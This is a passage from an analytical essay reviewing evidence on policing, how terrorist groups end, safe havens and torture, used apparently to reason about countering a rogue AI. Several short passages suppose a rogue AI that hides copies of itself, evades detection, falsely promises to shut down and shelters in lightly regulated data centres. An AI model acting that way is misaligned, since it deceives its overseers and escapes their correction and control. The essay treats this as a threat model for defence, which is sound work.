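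All these surveys share a weakness, which the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep set out in a 2017 review. People who already trust the police may judge the same traffic stop more kindly, so trust might produce the impression of fairness rather than result from it. The survey of Muslim Americans also recorded what people said they would do, and probably few of them had ever had a plot to report.

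Experiments testing Tyler's theory have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, officers at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script designed to be fair and respectful, and drivers afterwards thought better of them. When police in Scotland tried a version of the same experiment, drivers' satisfaction and trust went down. In three American cities, David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) gave randomly chosen officers 40 hours of training in fair treatment and sent them to high-crime streets. Crime there fell by 14 per cent compared with similar streets policed by officers without the training, although the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Residents did not regard the trained officers as significantly more legitimate, so the fall in crime probably was not caused by greater legitimacy, as Tyler's theory would propose.

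### Community policing in six countries

The largest experiment in community policing found no benefit. Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein, Fotini Christia and colleagues ran it with police forces in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda (*Community Policing Does Not Build Citizen Trust in Police or Reduce Crime in the Global South*, 2021). Each force designed its own programme from a common set of methods, including foot patrols, public meetings, new ways to report problems, and joint efforts to solve them. The researchers randomly chose which areas got the programme. They surveyed 18,382 citizens and 874 police officers, using the same measures everywhere, and published their analysis plan in advance.

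People in the chosen areas saw more of the police, but they did not trust or cooperate with them more, and crime did not fall. Six failed trials in such different countries are much harder to blame on bad design or an unlucky year than one would be.

Blair and colleagues blamed the way police forces carried out the programmes. Senior officers had other priorities, and many of those who had supported the work moved to new posts before it was finished. Local officers often lacked the staff, vehicles or fuel to follow up what residents told them. In Berman and colleagues' model, this inability to follow up corresponds to a very low h(m). A resident who reports a drug dealer takes a risk and gains nothing if the police don't respond.

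This explanation is plausible, but Blair and colleagues reached it after seeing the results, and their experiment did not test it. The programmes also increased contact with the police without necessarily making officers fairer, so their failure is stronger evidence against meetings and patrols than against Tyler's theory. It does rule out a simple version of the theory, in which friendlier policing is enough to bring in more tips.

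### When restraint brings information

Restraint helps a defender get information when civilians know something useful, can pass it on safely, and blame whichever side harms them. The defender must also be able to act on what they say. These conditions explain some of the conflicting results on brutality. The Russian shelling that reduced attacks in Chechnya may have worked by driving away the insurgents' suppliers, which would not depend on informers. Mafia members who testified against their bosses knew a great deal but needed protection before they would speak.

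A defender AI would depend on different informers. The people best placed to notice a rogue AI may be data-centre engineers, chip dealers, bank staff and people who work for it without knowing it, and other AI agents might report it too. Most of these people work for firms with lawyers and security departments, so they may have less to fear than a villager at a roadblock, unless the AI can find out who talked and harm them. They would also have to trust the defender with their employer's data. A company that expects an investigation to expose its customers' files or shut down its servers has a reason to keep quiet about a break-in.

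Knowing whom to blame may be the hardest condition to meet. Afghans did not send in more tips after mortar fire, whose source they often could not see. Someone who loses money to a rogue AI may think an ordinary fraudster took it, and a company may mistake stolen computing time for a billing error.

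## How do terrorist and insurgent groups end?

A tip from the public is most useful when it leads to an arrest, but ending a group takes many arrests, and some groups end in other ways. In the RAND study *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) examined 648 groups that used terrorism at some point between 1968 and 2006. They defined terrorism as political violence against noncombatants by anyone other than a national government. The groups ranged from bands with fewer than 100 members to rebel armies with more than 10,000.

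By 2006, 244 of the groups were still active. Another 136 had splintered, and their members had joined other groups and continued terrorism. The other 268 had ended, and most of their members had stopped using terrorism. Jones and Libicki chose one main reason for each ending. In 114 cases (43 per cent), the members turned to nonviolent politics, and in 107 (40 per cent), police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. Twenty-seven groups (10 per cent) achieved their aims, and armies defeated 20 (7 per cent).

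Jones and Libicki concluded from this that the United States should rely mainly on police and intelligence work against al-Qaida and stop talking about a "war on terrorism".

### Forty per cent of what?

The percentages look very different when they include the groups that splintered or survived.

| | Groups | Share of the 268 that ended | Share of the 404 that ended or splintered | Share of all 648 |
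|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43% | 28% | 18% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 26% | 17% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Splintered | 136 | – | 34% | 21% |
| Still active | 244 | – | – | 38% |

Policing therefore ended about one group in six. That figure slightly understates the success of policing, because some of the groups active in 2006 were new and may have fallen to arrests later. But 40 per cent is too high a forecast for a group that exists today, because it covers only groups that ended, and nobody knows in advance which groups will end. Leaving out the splintered groups also hides some failures, since the police have not solved the problem if arrests break up a group and its members go on bombing under another name.

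The gap is widest for religious groups. Only 45 of them, or 32 per cent, had ended or splintered, compared with 62 per cent of groups of all kinds. Of those 45, 26 splintered and policing ended 13. Policing therefore ended 68 per cent of the religious groups that ended without splintering, but only about 9 per cent of all religious groups.

The political category is also broader than it sounds. It includes the Provisional IRA, which gave up its campaign after long negotiations, and tiny protest groups that never negotiated with anyone. One of these bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany in 1995 over the imprisonment of the American journalist Mumia Abu-Jamal, and then gave up violence. Some of the victories were not the result of terrorism. Armenian militants got an independent Armenia when the Soviet Union collapsed, which they did nothing to cause.

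### Aims and size

Jones and Libicki ranked groups' aims from narrow to broad. The narrowest were to preserve the status quo or change a policy, followed by winning territory or a new regime. The broadest were to build an empire across several countries or bring about a social revolution. Groups with narrower aims were more likely to end through politics, which makes sense because a government loses less by giving way to them. No group that wanted an empire or a social revolution won.

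The ranking is less clear in the middle, where one chapter lists regime change among the narrow aims and another lists it among the broad ones. The study's main example of a settlement is the FMLN, a guerrilla coalition that fought El Salvador's government for twelve years. Jones and Libicki describe its aims as mostly about policy, because it wanted democratic elections, land reform and an end to repression. But by the time it signed a peace agreement in 1992, the FMLN had lost Soviet support and the war had reached a stalemate. Groups may narrow their demands because they no longer expect to win, so modest aims can result from the fighting as well as help end it.

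A group's size seems to matter more than its aims. Police often ended groups with fewer than 1,000 members but almost never ended larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time. In Jones and Libicki's statistical analysis, peak size explained 32 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and adding all the other factors, including aims, raised this only to 34 per cent. They warn that the cause may run the other way, since a group that survives longer has more time to recruit.

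### Police and armies face different groups

The 7 per cent figure for military force is a share of endings, not a success rate. The database records how each group ended but not what governments tried against it, so the data cannot show how often armies or police succeeded when governments used them. Governments also tend to send the army after groups that are too strong for the police.

Jones and Libicki partly correct for this by separating out 84 groups that were also fighting an insurgency. Half of these were still active. Even among the 38 that had ended without splintering, politics was the most common ending, with 18 cases. Ten groups won, armies defeated eight (21 per cent), and police defeated two (5 per cent). Among the 230 other groups that had ended, armies defeated 12 (5 per cent) and police 105 (46 per cent). The overall figures therefore mostly describe small groups and are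 a poor guide to fighting a large one.

Choosing one main cause for each group's end creates another problem, because methods work together. Jones and Libicki acknowledge that arrests can make terrorism so dangerous and tiring that members choose politics. A coder could also reasonably classify their case study of military force, the Sunni Awakening in Iraq's Anbar province, as policing, because tribal leaders persuaded thousands of men to join the local police. Ramadi's police force doubled to 8,000 by December 2006. One American lieutenant estimated that 10 per cent of his side's intelligence was good enough to act on, compared with 90 per cent of the Iraqi police's.

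### How Japanese police broke Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, punctured bags of the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains. They killed 12 people and injured more than 5,000. The cult's founder, Shōkō Asahara, had predicted a world war that only his followers and a few others would survive.

Before this attack, cult members had murdered a lawyer who represented worried parents, along with his wife and son, in 1989. In June 1994 they released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people. But Japanese law barred the police from preventive surveillance and gave registered religious bodies strong protection from official interference, so the police handled complaints against the cult cautiously. Jones and Libicki think these limits helped the cult build up money and chemical weapons unnoticed.

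Two days after the subway attack, police raided 25 of the cult's sites. By mid-May they had arrested more than 200 members and found Asahara in one of the cult's buildings. The total passed 400 by mid-1996. Most of the arrests were for offences unrelated to sarin, such as kidnapping and drug crimes, and police held some senior figures for trespass, perjury or libel. A court withdrew the cult's legal status as a religious body, which ended its tax exemption, and another ruling made it bankrupt so that its assets could go towards compensating victims.

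The government also asked an independent commission to use a 1952 law against subversion, which would have stopped the cult from recruiting or raising money. The commission refused in January 1997 because it saw too little evidence that the cult could keep carrying out attacks. The cult, renamed Aleph, survived under official surveillance but gave up terrorism.

Legal restraint seems to have hampered the police considerably before Aum's subway attack but fairly little afterwards. They needed some new powers, but much of what they did was enforce ordinary criminal law. Aum was also an easy target once they started looking, because it had known buildings, a famous leader and no force that could fight the state, and it operated in a country whose government controlled all its territory. If the first attack had killed a million people, a successful investigation afterwards would have done little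 to make up for it.

### Cronin's six endings

Audrey Kurth Cronin, in *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), divides the endings differently. Her six pathways are:

- the capture or killing of the leader
- negotiation
- success
- failure, when a group collapses from within or loses its supporters
- repression by the police or army
- reorientation, when a group turns to ordinary crime or a larger war

A group that gives up terrorism for drug trafficking or a civil war may do more harm than before, so counting this as an ending can be misleading.

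Cronin also gives percentages for all 457 groups in her sample, including those that had not ended. About 18 per cent had entered negotiations, and fewer than 5 per cent had achieved their main aims. The second figure is close to the 4 per cent of all groups that won in Jones and Libicki's data, so the two studies disagree less about how often terrorism succeeds than their headline numbers suggest.

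A group can fit several of Cronin's pathways at once. In 1992 a Peruvian police unit captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Maoist insurgency Shining Path. The insurgency then declined steeply, but the army had also been fighting it for a decade, and some of the remaining fighters went into the cocaine trade. Jones and Libicki coded the removal of a leader as policing or military force, depending on who did it, so their data cannot show whether losing a leader ended a group.

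### Does removing the leader work?

Three researchers have directly tested whether removing leaders ends groups, with different results. Jenna Jordan, in *When Heads Roll* (2009), studied 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. She counted a removal as a success if the group was inactive for the next two years. Groups that lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that did not, and large, old and religious groups were especially resilient.

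Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that groups that lost a leader ended sooner. The effect was strongest in a group's first year, halved by the time the group was ten years old, and had probably disappeared by about twenty.

Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) looked at 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders. When an attempt succeeded, the government was about 30 percentage points more likely to defeat the insurgents than when it failed.

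The studies used different tests of success. Price counted endings that came many years after the leader's removal, and only about 30 per cent of the groups in his data that lost a leader ended within two years. Jordan's shorter time limit misses slow declines, but Price's approach may count endings that the leader's removal did not cause. Johnston measured whether the government won its war, which can happen while some insurgents are still active.

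The two studies also made different comparisons. Jordan compared groups that lost leaders with groups that did not. Governments try hardest to find the leaders of dangerous groups, and they have more chances to catch one the longer a group lasts. The groups that lose leaders are therefore tougher than average, which makes removal look less useful in Jordan's comparison. Johnston avoided much of this problem by comparing successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones. A missile may miss a commander only because he left the house ten minutes early, so the two sets of insurgencies should be fairly similar. Johnston's study provides the best evidence that removing a leader can help, but it covers only insurgencies in which a government could already get close to the leader, so it is of little use for judging the effect on small terrorist cells.

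Whether capturing a leader appears to have worked can depend heavily on when the result is judged. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began an insurgency in Turkey in 1984, and Turkish agents captured its founder, Abdullah Öcalan, in 1999. He told his fighters to stop, and they largely did. After two years the capture looked like a great success, but the fighters went back to war in 2004.

### ETA and the FARC

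Several of the groups that were still active in 2006 have since ended or nearly ended. ETA, which killed more than 800 people campaigning for an independent Basque state, gave up violence in 2011 and dissolved in 2018 without winning independence. Spanish and French police had arrested one commander after another, sometimes only months apart. Spain had also banned the party closest to ETA, and many of ETA's political allies had decided they would win more votes without the bombings. Either policing or politics could plausibly have been the main cause. Illegal methods did less to end the campaign. Death squads with links to Spain's interior ministry killed 27 people in the 1980s, and ETA kept fighting for more than twenty years afterwards.

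The FARC, a Marxist insurgency in Colombia, had perhaps 20,000 fighters at its peak around 2002. Over the next decade, the army cut that number by more than half and killed several FARC leaders, including Alfonso Cano in 2011. His successor continued the peace contacts Cano had begun. Under a 2016 peace agreement, the FARC disarmed and became a political party with ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms. Former fighters who confessed to serious crimes could avoid prison.

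Some units rejected the deal from the start. Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, took up arms again in 2019 and accused the government of betraying the agreement. By the mid-2020s the dissident groups had several thousand members and made money from cocaine and illegal gold mining. Most of the original fighters, however, stayed out of the war. An analyst using Jones and Libicki's categories would have to choose between politics and splintering, although both happened.

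Large insurgencies can still end in outright victory for one side, as with Sri Lanka's army in 2009 and the Taliban in 2021.

### The PKK in late 2026

The PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disband, after Öcalan called on it from prison to end the armed struggle. The war had killed more than 40,000 people. On 10 August 2026 Turkey's parliament voted 468 to 88 for a law on disarmament and the return of former fighters. According to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), the law lets lower-ranking members come home if they took no part in killings or other serious crimes, but excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders.

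The law took effect on 18 August. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), fighters get nothing from it until security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and given up all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms this. The state will then defer prosecutions for five or ten years, depending on the offence.

On 8 October the PKK's leadership said that its last fighters had left Turkey. But fighters can leave without disarming, as The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) points out, and no independent party has counted the fighters or their weapons. Each side wants the other to take the irreversible step first. Cemil Bayık, a PKK leader, complained that the law does not clearly link giving up weapons to a move into democratic politics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey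 disarmament process could stall without political reforms*.

Jones and Libicki cite Barbara Walter's research on civil wars, which found that settlements almost always failed unless a third party enforced or verified them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament to form panel to monitor PKK disarmament* reports that the speaker of Turkey's parliament has ruled out such a role, saying that no foreign state or international organisation needs to monitor the process. The same newspaper's *Monitoring panel holds first meeting on anti-terror bid* reports that parliament's own monitoring committee first met on 4 December, with 15 of its 19 seats filled because two opposition parties stayed away. The PKK's campaign may be over, but it is too early to count the group as ended.

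### What settlements and arrests depend on

A settlement is possible only if the group wants something the state can grant. The FARC could accept seats in Congress and the FMLN could accept elections, but no single government could give al-Qaida a caliphate across the Middle East. The group also needs leaders whom most members will obey, and the state needs a way to check that the group has disarmed.

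Disarmament was difficult to verify even in El Salvador, where the United Nations supervised it. The FMLN reported in December 1992 that it had handed over or destroyed all its weapons. The following May, a hidden arms store blew up by accident, and the FMLN then admitted to 114 more. The peace survived. If a rogue AI promised to shut itself down, its compliance would be much harder to verify, because a copy of its software is far easier to hide than a store of rifles.

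To end a group through arrests, police must be able to find the people it cannot easily replace. Japanese police ended Aum's terrorism without imprisoning every believer. They took away its leader, chemists and money, and the remaining followers could not easily make sarin without them.

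## How much do safe havens and foreign sponsors matter?

The people a group cannot easily replace may live in another country, where its enemy's police cannot arrest them. ETA's leaders lived in south-west France for years while the group's members bombed Spain. The political scientist Idean Salehyan found that most rebel organisations since 1945 had operated from neighbouring countries, according to The North Texan, a university magazine.

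A sanctuary is a place where a group can rest, treat its wounded, train recruits and organise out of its enemy's reach. It removes much of a strong army's advantage, because the army can use its strength only when it can make the enemy fight. Guerrillas with a sanctuary can retreat there when a large force arrives and come back when the garrison is small or tired. The army therefore has to guard every town all year against guerrillas who need to be strong only on the day they attack.

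### Mountains, weak neighbours and willing hosts

Some sanctuaries are inside the country at war. Mao's communists survived in the 1930s by marching to a remote part of north-west China. Such places have little legal protection, since a government may send troops anywhere on its own territory, but mountains and jungle make searching for insurgents slow and expensive.

Other sanctuaries are in neighbouring states that are unable to expel the insurgents. Bhutan, which has a tiny army, spent years trying to persuade Indian separatists to leave.

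A neighbour may also be able to act against a group but unwilling to. It may tolerate the group, as Russia tolerates ransomware gangs that attack foreigners, or it may be an external sponsor, a foreign state that gives the group money, arms, shelter or protection. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) describes sponsorship as a common alternative to attacking a rival directly. Outsiders often struggle to tell an unwilling host from a weak one, because an unwilling government can claim to be too weak to act.

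### Why pursuit stops at the border

Rebels can walk across a border that a rule-bound defender needs legal grounds to cross. Inside its own country, the defender can usually get permission to search a house or attack a camp, but no judge at home can authorise a raid abroad. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force on another's territory only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, unless the other state consents. The United States and some other governments argue that self-defence covers attacks on armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, but many states reject this.

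*Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict* (Salehyan, 2010) explains why an army that crosses a border to attack rebel camps still has problems. It has few informers there and knows little about the area. It also cannot stay to govern, so the rebels can reopen their camps when it leaves.

A raid on a safe haven may also start a war with the country that hosts it. Salehyan lists 41 pairs of countries in the 1990s and 2000s in which one country's rebels used the other's territory extensively. In 24 pairs the two states threatened or fought each other, in six they cooperated, and in 11 they did neither. Many of the hostile pairs were already enemies, but rebels could also cause fighting between states that wanted good relations. Thailand was helping Myanmar join ASEAN in the 1990s, yet their soldiers clashed several times because Myanmar's troops kept crossing the border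 to chase ethnic rebels. Rwanda twice invaded what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo in pursuit of Hutu rebels. The second invasion drew in several other African armies and led to a war in which millions of people died.

### Eighty-nine insurgencies

Ben Connable and Martin Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), another RAND study, covers 89 insurgencies. Governments won 28 and lost 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were still going on. The table sorts all 89 twice, first by whether the rebels had a haven in a neighbouring country and then by who supported them.

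| | Rebels won | Mixed | Government won | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign haven | 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Haven in a state unable to stop them | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Haven in a state that allowed it | 20 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| No outside support | 1 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Support from non-state groups only | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| State sponsor that stayed | 19 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| State sponsor that withdrew | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

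Excluding mixed and unfinished wars, rebels with a willing host won 20 of 32, and rebels without a foreign haven won 3 of 16. Sponsorship made an even larger difference. Rebels won 19 of 22 wars when a state sponsor stayed with them and 2 of 10 when it withdrew.

Havens in weak states seem less useful. Only ten wars with such havens had ended, and the rebels had won three of them, slightly below their average across all finished wars. Connable and Libicki suggest that a willing host may help mainly through the money, weapons and training that often come with the shelter. Among wars with a clear winner, rebels won 19 of 35 in hilly or otherwise difficult terrain and 7 of 19 in easier terrain, but this gap is too small to rule out chance.

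A haven may prolong a war even if it does not bring victory. Salehyan's *Transnational Rebels* (2007) found that civil conflicts between 1951 and 1999 lasted longer when rebels had bases abroad. This may be partly because a government cannot check whether fighters in another country have disarmed, which makes a peace agreement harder to trust. Turkey has this problem with the PKK.

### Do sponsors choose winners?

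The figures on sponsors may overstate how much sponsors help rebels. A foreign government has little reason to arm a group that is about to collapse, so sponsored rebels may have been stronger from the start. Sponsors may also leave because the rebels they support are losing. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011), which Salehyan wrote with two colleagues, treats sponsorship as a choice by both sides and finds that moderately strong groups were the most likely to have a sponsor. Very weak groups attract few offers, and very strong ones have less need to accept a foreign government's conditions.

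Connable and Libicki warn that outside support may go to rebels who would have won anyway. Their regression on the 73 finished wars estimates how strongly each factor is linked to the outcome with the others held constant. State sponsorship was one of only two statistically significant factors, and having a haven fell just short of significance. But the regression treats losing a sponsor as worse for rebels than never having had one, and the table gives little support for that. Rebels won 2 of the 17 finished wars in which a sponsor withdrew and 1 of the 17 in which they had no outside support.

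Cases where a sponsor leaves for reasons unrelated to the fighting provide a better test. Greek communist guerrillas depended on Yugoslavia for supplies and shelter until July 1949, when its leader, Tito, closed the border because they had sided with Stalin against him. They lost the war within months. But by then the Greek army had roughly doubled in size since 1946 and had a better commander, and the guerrillas had begun to hold ground like a regular army, which made them easier to attack. Losing Yugoslavia probably hastened a defeat that was already likely.

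### The Taliban and Pakistan

American and allied Afghan forces drove the Taliban from power in late 2001. The survivors retreated to Pakistan, mainly to the city of Quetta and the tribal areas along the border. Connable and Libicki write that by 2006 the Taliban had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan.

Pakistan sheltered Taliban leaders, and there is considerable evidence that its main intelligence service, the ISI, helped them. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American military officer, told the Senate that the Haqqani network, a powerful Taliban faction, was a "veritable arm" of the ISI. A NATO report leaked in 2012, based on interrogations of about 4,000 prisoners, concluded that the ISI knew where senior Taliban leaders lived. In 2015 Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan until 2008, told the Guardian that the ISI had cultivated the Taliban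 after 2001 to counter Indian influence in Afghanistan.

Pakistan's governments denied backing the insurgency. They pointed out that militants had killed thousands of Pakistani soldiers, and that Pakistan had arrested one of the Taliban's founders, Abdul Ghani Baradar, in 2010. But the army mostly fought the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that attacked Pakistan itself. In 2016 Sartaj Aziz, the prime minister's foreign affairs adviser, said that Pakistan had some influence over the Afghan Taliban because their leaders and families lived in Pakistan. His remarks are good evidence of shelter and contact, but weaker evidence of how much money or how many weapons Pakistan supplied, or of whether the ISI directed the Taliban's operations.

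The United States was far stronger than Pakistan but could not treat Quetta as a battlefield. American drones struck the tribal areas hundreds of times, but most of the Taliban's leadership lived elsewhere. American forces in Afghanistan also relied on supplies brought by road through Pakistan. When American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at border posts in November 2011, Pakistan closed the roads for seven months.

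The Taliban had had a haven in Pakistan for nearly twenty years when the Afghan government fell in August 2021. Some former Afghan officials blame Pakistan for the collapse, but the haven alone cannot explain its timing. The American government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction concluded that the most important immediate cause was the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors, under an agreement that Washington made with the Taliban in 2020 without the Afghan government. Afghan soldiers had relied on American air strikes, which fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and on foreign contractors who maintained their aircraft. Other accounts emphasise corruption. Commanders drew pay for soldiers who did not exist, and many garrisons negotiated their surrender because they saw no point in dying for the government.

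These explanations are compatible, because the haven kept the Taliban's leadership alive long enough to benefit when the Afghan government lost its own sponsor. Pakistan now accuses the Taliban government of giving the Pakistani Taliban a haven, and in October 2025 the two countries' forces fought across the border.

### The Morice Line

France faced a similar problem in Algeria after Tunisia became independent in 1956 and let Algerian rebels train on its territory. By September 1957 the French army had built the Morice Line along the Tunisian border. HistoryNet describes an 8-foot electric fence carrying 5,000 volts, with barbed wire and a minefield on each side. The line ran 285 miles from the sea to the Sahara.

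Fighters could cut the fence, but this set off an alarm that showed French troops where to go. *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire, reports that rebel violence fell by 25 per cent in 1957 and rebel losses doubled to 33,000. The line can explain only part of this, because it was not finished until September and paratroopers were also breaking the FLN's network in Algiers that year. Its clearest test came in early 1958, when the FLN sent large units across and French troops destroyed many of them. After that, most of the fighters in Tunisia stayed there.

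France built the line on territory it governed, so it did not breach Tunisia's sovereignty. But in February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, claiming a right to pursue rebels across the border. The raid killed 69 people and wounded 130, according to Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*. France had to accept British and American mediation, and the bombing added to the political crisis that brought down the French government in May.

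The barrier could not make Algerians accept French rule, and it left the FLN's army across the border intact. When France conceded independence in 1962, the FLN had roughly 30,000 trained soldiers in Tunisia and Morocco. They entered Algeria and helped their commander's political ally, Ahmed Ben Bella, take power.

### What has worked against havens

The political scientist Paul Staniland used the Morice Line to argue for a barrier between Iraq and Syria. In *For a more secure Iraq, wall off Syria*, published in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that the line had cut infiltration from Tunisia by 90 per cent, and that India, Israel, Morocco and Turkey had also used border defences successfully. Morocco's 1,600-mile wall in Western Sahara keeps out the Polisario guerrillas, who have bases in Algeria. These defences have mostly suppressed insurgents rather than defeated them. Polisario still exists,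 and in 2020 it ended a ceasefire with Morocco that had lasted almost thirty years.

Barriers can also change how rebels behave. *The Fortification Dilemma* (2024) uses declassified military data from Iraq to argue that rebels who lose foreign supplies have to rely more on local people. They treat civilians better and switch from conventional to guerrilla attacks. A government that closes its border may therefore face a weaker enemy but have to compete harder for the population's support.

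Pressure on the host has worked when the host could expel the rebels and had more to lose by keeping them. In 1998 Turkey massed troops on its border with Syria and threatened war unless Syria stopped sheltering Öcalan, the PKK's leader. Syria made him leave that October, four months before his capture. Threats are less useful against a host that is too weak to comply. Bhutan needed help, and India provided considerable assistance when Bhutan's army finally attacked the separatists' camps in December 2003, its first military operation in 140 years. A country with lightly regulated data centres might likewise need technical help to remove a rogue AI from them.

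Spain got France's cooperation against ETA without threatening war. France had long treated many ETA members as refugees, but in the mid-1980s it began to deport and extradite them, and its police later helped arrest the group's commanders.

Governments have also bargained with sponsors. Sudan and Eritrea, which were backing each other's rebels, agreed to stop in 1999 after coming close to war. In 1975 Iraq gave Iran a share of a disputed waterway, and in return the Shah stopped supporting Iraq's Kurdish rebels, whose revolt collapsed within weeks. The Kurdish case is better evidence than the Greek one that losing a sponsor can cause defeat, because the Shah's decision had little to do with how the Kurds were fighting.

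Such bargains last only while both governments want them to. Iraq renounced the agreement in 1980 and invaded Iran, and each country went back to arming the other's rebels. Such bargains also leave the rebels' grievances unresolved. In southern Thailand, Malay Muslim insurgents faded after Malaysia agreed to deny them sanctuary, but the Thai government offered the region little development or political reform. Connable and Libicki report that a new insurgency began there around 2001, with looser groups that had no central leaders for the government to bargain with or arrest.

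## Do torture, bulk surveillance and detention without trial work?

A government facing a group with no known leaders must first identify its members. Informers, warrants and trials take time, and governments under attack have often turned instead to torture, bulk surveillance and detention without trial. Torture violates a restraint on means, because international law forbids it whatever the prisoner has done. Bulk surveillance and detention without trial mainly remove restraints on procedure, so a legislature can make them lawful.

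The agencies that use these methods hold most of the evidence about them. They may have to hide a success to protect a source, which could make the methods look less effective than they are. They also have reason to exaggerate their successes, because they need to show results to justify their budgets and sometimes to keep their officers out of prison.

### The CIA's prisoners

The case for torture is that some prisoners know things that could save lives and will not reveal them willingly. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA feared another attack and believed that al-Qaida's leaders knew how to resist ordinary questioning. It held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. Interrogators slammed prisoners into walls, shut them in boxes, kept some awake for up to 180 hours, and waterboarded three, pouring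 water over their faces to make them feel they were drowning.

In December 2014 the Senate's intelligence committee published the summary of its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's staff worked from 6.2 million pages of CIA files, according to Calabresi (2014) in Time. They checked the 20 successes that the CIA had most often credited to its interrogation techniques and rejected the CIA's claim in every case. In some cases, nothing the prisoner said had contributed to the success. In the others, the CIA already had the information, or the prisoner had given it before the techniques were used. The committee also found that the programme led to false confessions and produced no useful intelligence about imminent attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate committee report on CIA interrogations*.

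Current and former officials disputed this. They said the programme had produced much of the information that the United States used against al-Qaida's leadership, according to Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014). Republicans on the committee published a dissent of more than 100 pages. The CIA admitted that it had run the programme badly at first, but maintained that prisoners had provided valuable intelligence after the techniques were used on them. Its director, John Brennan, said it was "unknowable" whether other methods would have worked as well.

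The committee and the CIA disagreed, for example, about the search for Osama bin Laden. The committee said that Hassan Ghul gave the best information the CIA got from any prisoner about bin Laden's courier, and that he gave it before the CIA used the techniques on him. The CIA replied that another prisoner had identified the man as a courier after undergoing them. It added that two senior prisoners had denied the courier's importance even after harsh treatment, which convinced analysts that he mattered. But such denials help only interrogators who already know enough to recognise them as lies.

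Critics of the committee point out that its staff did not interview the CIA officers involved. This is a weakness, but the files did include messages that officers wrote at the time, before they had to defend the programme in public. The CIA's position also depends on a weaker claim than its officials once made. They had told the White House and Congress that the techniques produced intelligence they could not have got otherwise, and the CIA could not show this.

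False information also did harm. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the CIA had sent to Egypt, said there that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members to use chemical weapons. The American government used his claim to argue for invading Iraq. He later said he had made it up to stop the torture.

### Torture and killings in Guatemala

The political scientist Christopher Sullivan (2014) pointed out that opponents and supporters of torture cite different prisoners. Opponents cite Abu Zubaydah, who identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the September 2001 attacks. An FBI interrogator said Abu Zubaydah did this under ordinary questioning and stopped talking when the CIA began to torture him. Supporters cite Mohammed, who reportedly began to cooperate after 183 rounds of waterboarding and a week without sleep. But other reports say the CIA went back to building rapport with him after the torture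 ended.

To get beyond individual cases, Christopher Sullivan (2014), in *The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency*, studied Guatemala's civil war, in which skilled soldiers tortured people with almost no fear of punishment. He used monthly records of violence in each municipality from 1977 to 1994 to compare the change in killings after soldiers tortured people in one place with the change in similar places where they had not. If torture had helped the army break up guerrilla units, killings by guerrillas should have fallen. They showed no reliable change, and killings by the army and its allies rose significantly.

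Christopher Sullivan suggests that the guerrillas adapted, for instance by reorganising after the army tortured their members. Even if a prisoner truthfully reveals the location of a safe house, his comrades may have left it the night he disappeared.

A fall in killings by the guerrillas might have been hard to detect in the study's data, because Guatemala's truth commission attributed only 3 per cent of the war's human rights violations and acts of violence to them. Killings by the army may also have risen because of offensives in which soldiers both tortured and killed, without one causing the other. Soldiers torture to punish and frighten people as well as to question them, so the results do not isolate the effect of torture used for interrogation.

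### What the Inquisition learned from torture

Torture probably does sometimes produce the truth. In *Anatomy of Torture* (2022), the political scientist Ron Hassner used trial records of the Spanish Inquisition, which tortured people in Spain and Mexico to uncover secret Jewish communities. The records often include the words of both torturers and victims, so Hassner could compare what people said under torture with what witnesses said without it.

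Testimony given under torture often agreed with testimony given without it about collaborators, places, events and religious practices, according to the abstract of an earlier article by Hassner, which Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020) quotes. The inquisitors still distrusted it, and used torture to test information they already had rather than to discover something new. But the historian François Soyer (2017) reads the records of the Spanish and Portuguese tribunals as evidence that torture was counterproductive.

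Agreement between witnesses is good evidence that a statement is true, but weaker evidence that torture was necessary. If the inquisitors already had testimony about a secret gathering, a tortured prisoner who confirmed it added little information. Prisoners could also have learned from the questions what the inquisitors wanted to hear, although this is less likely when a confession includes details nobody had mentioned.

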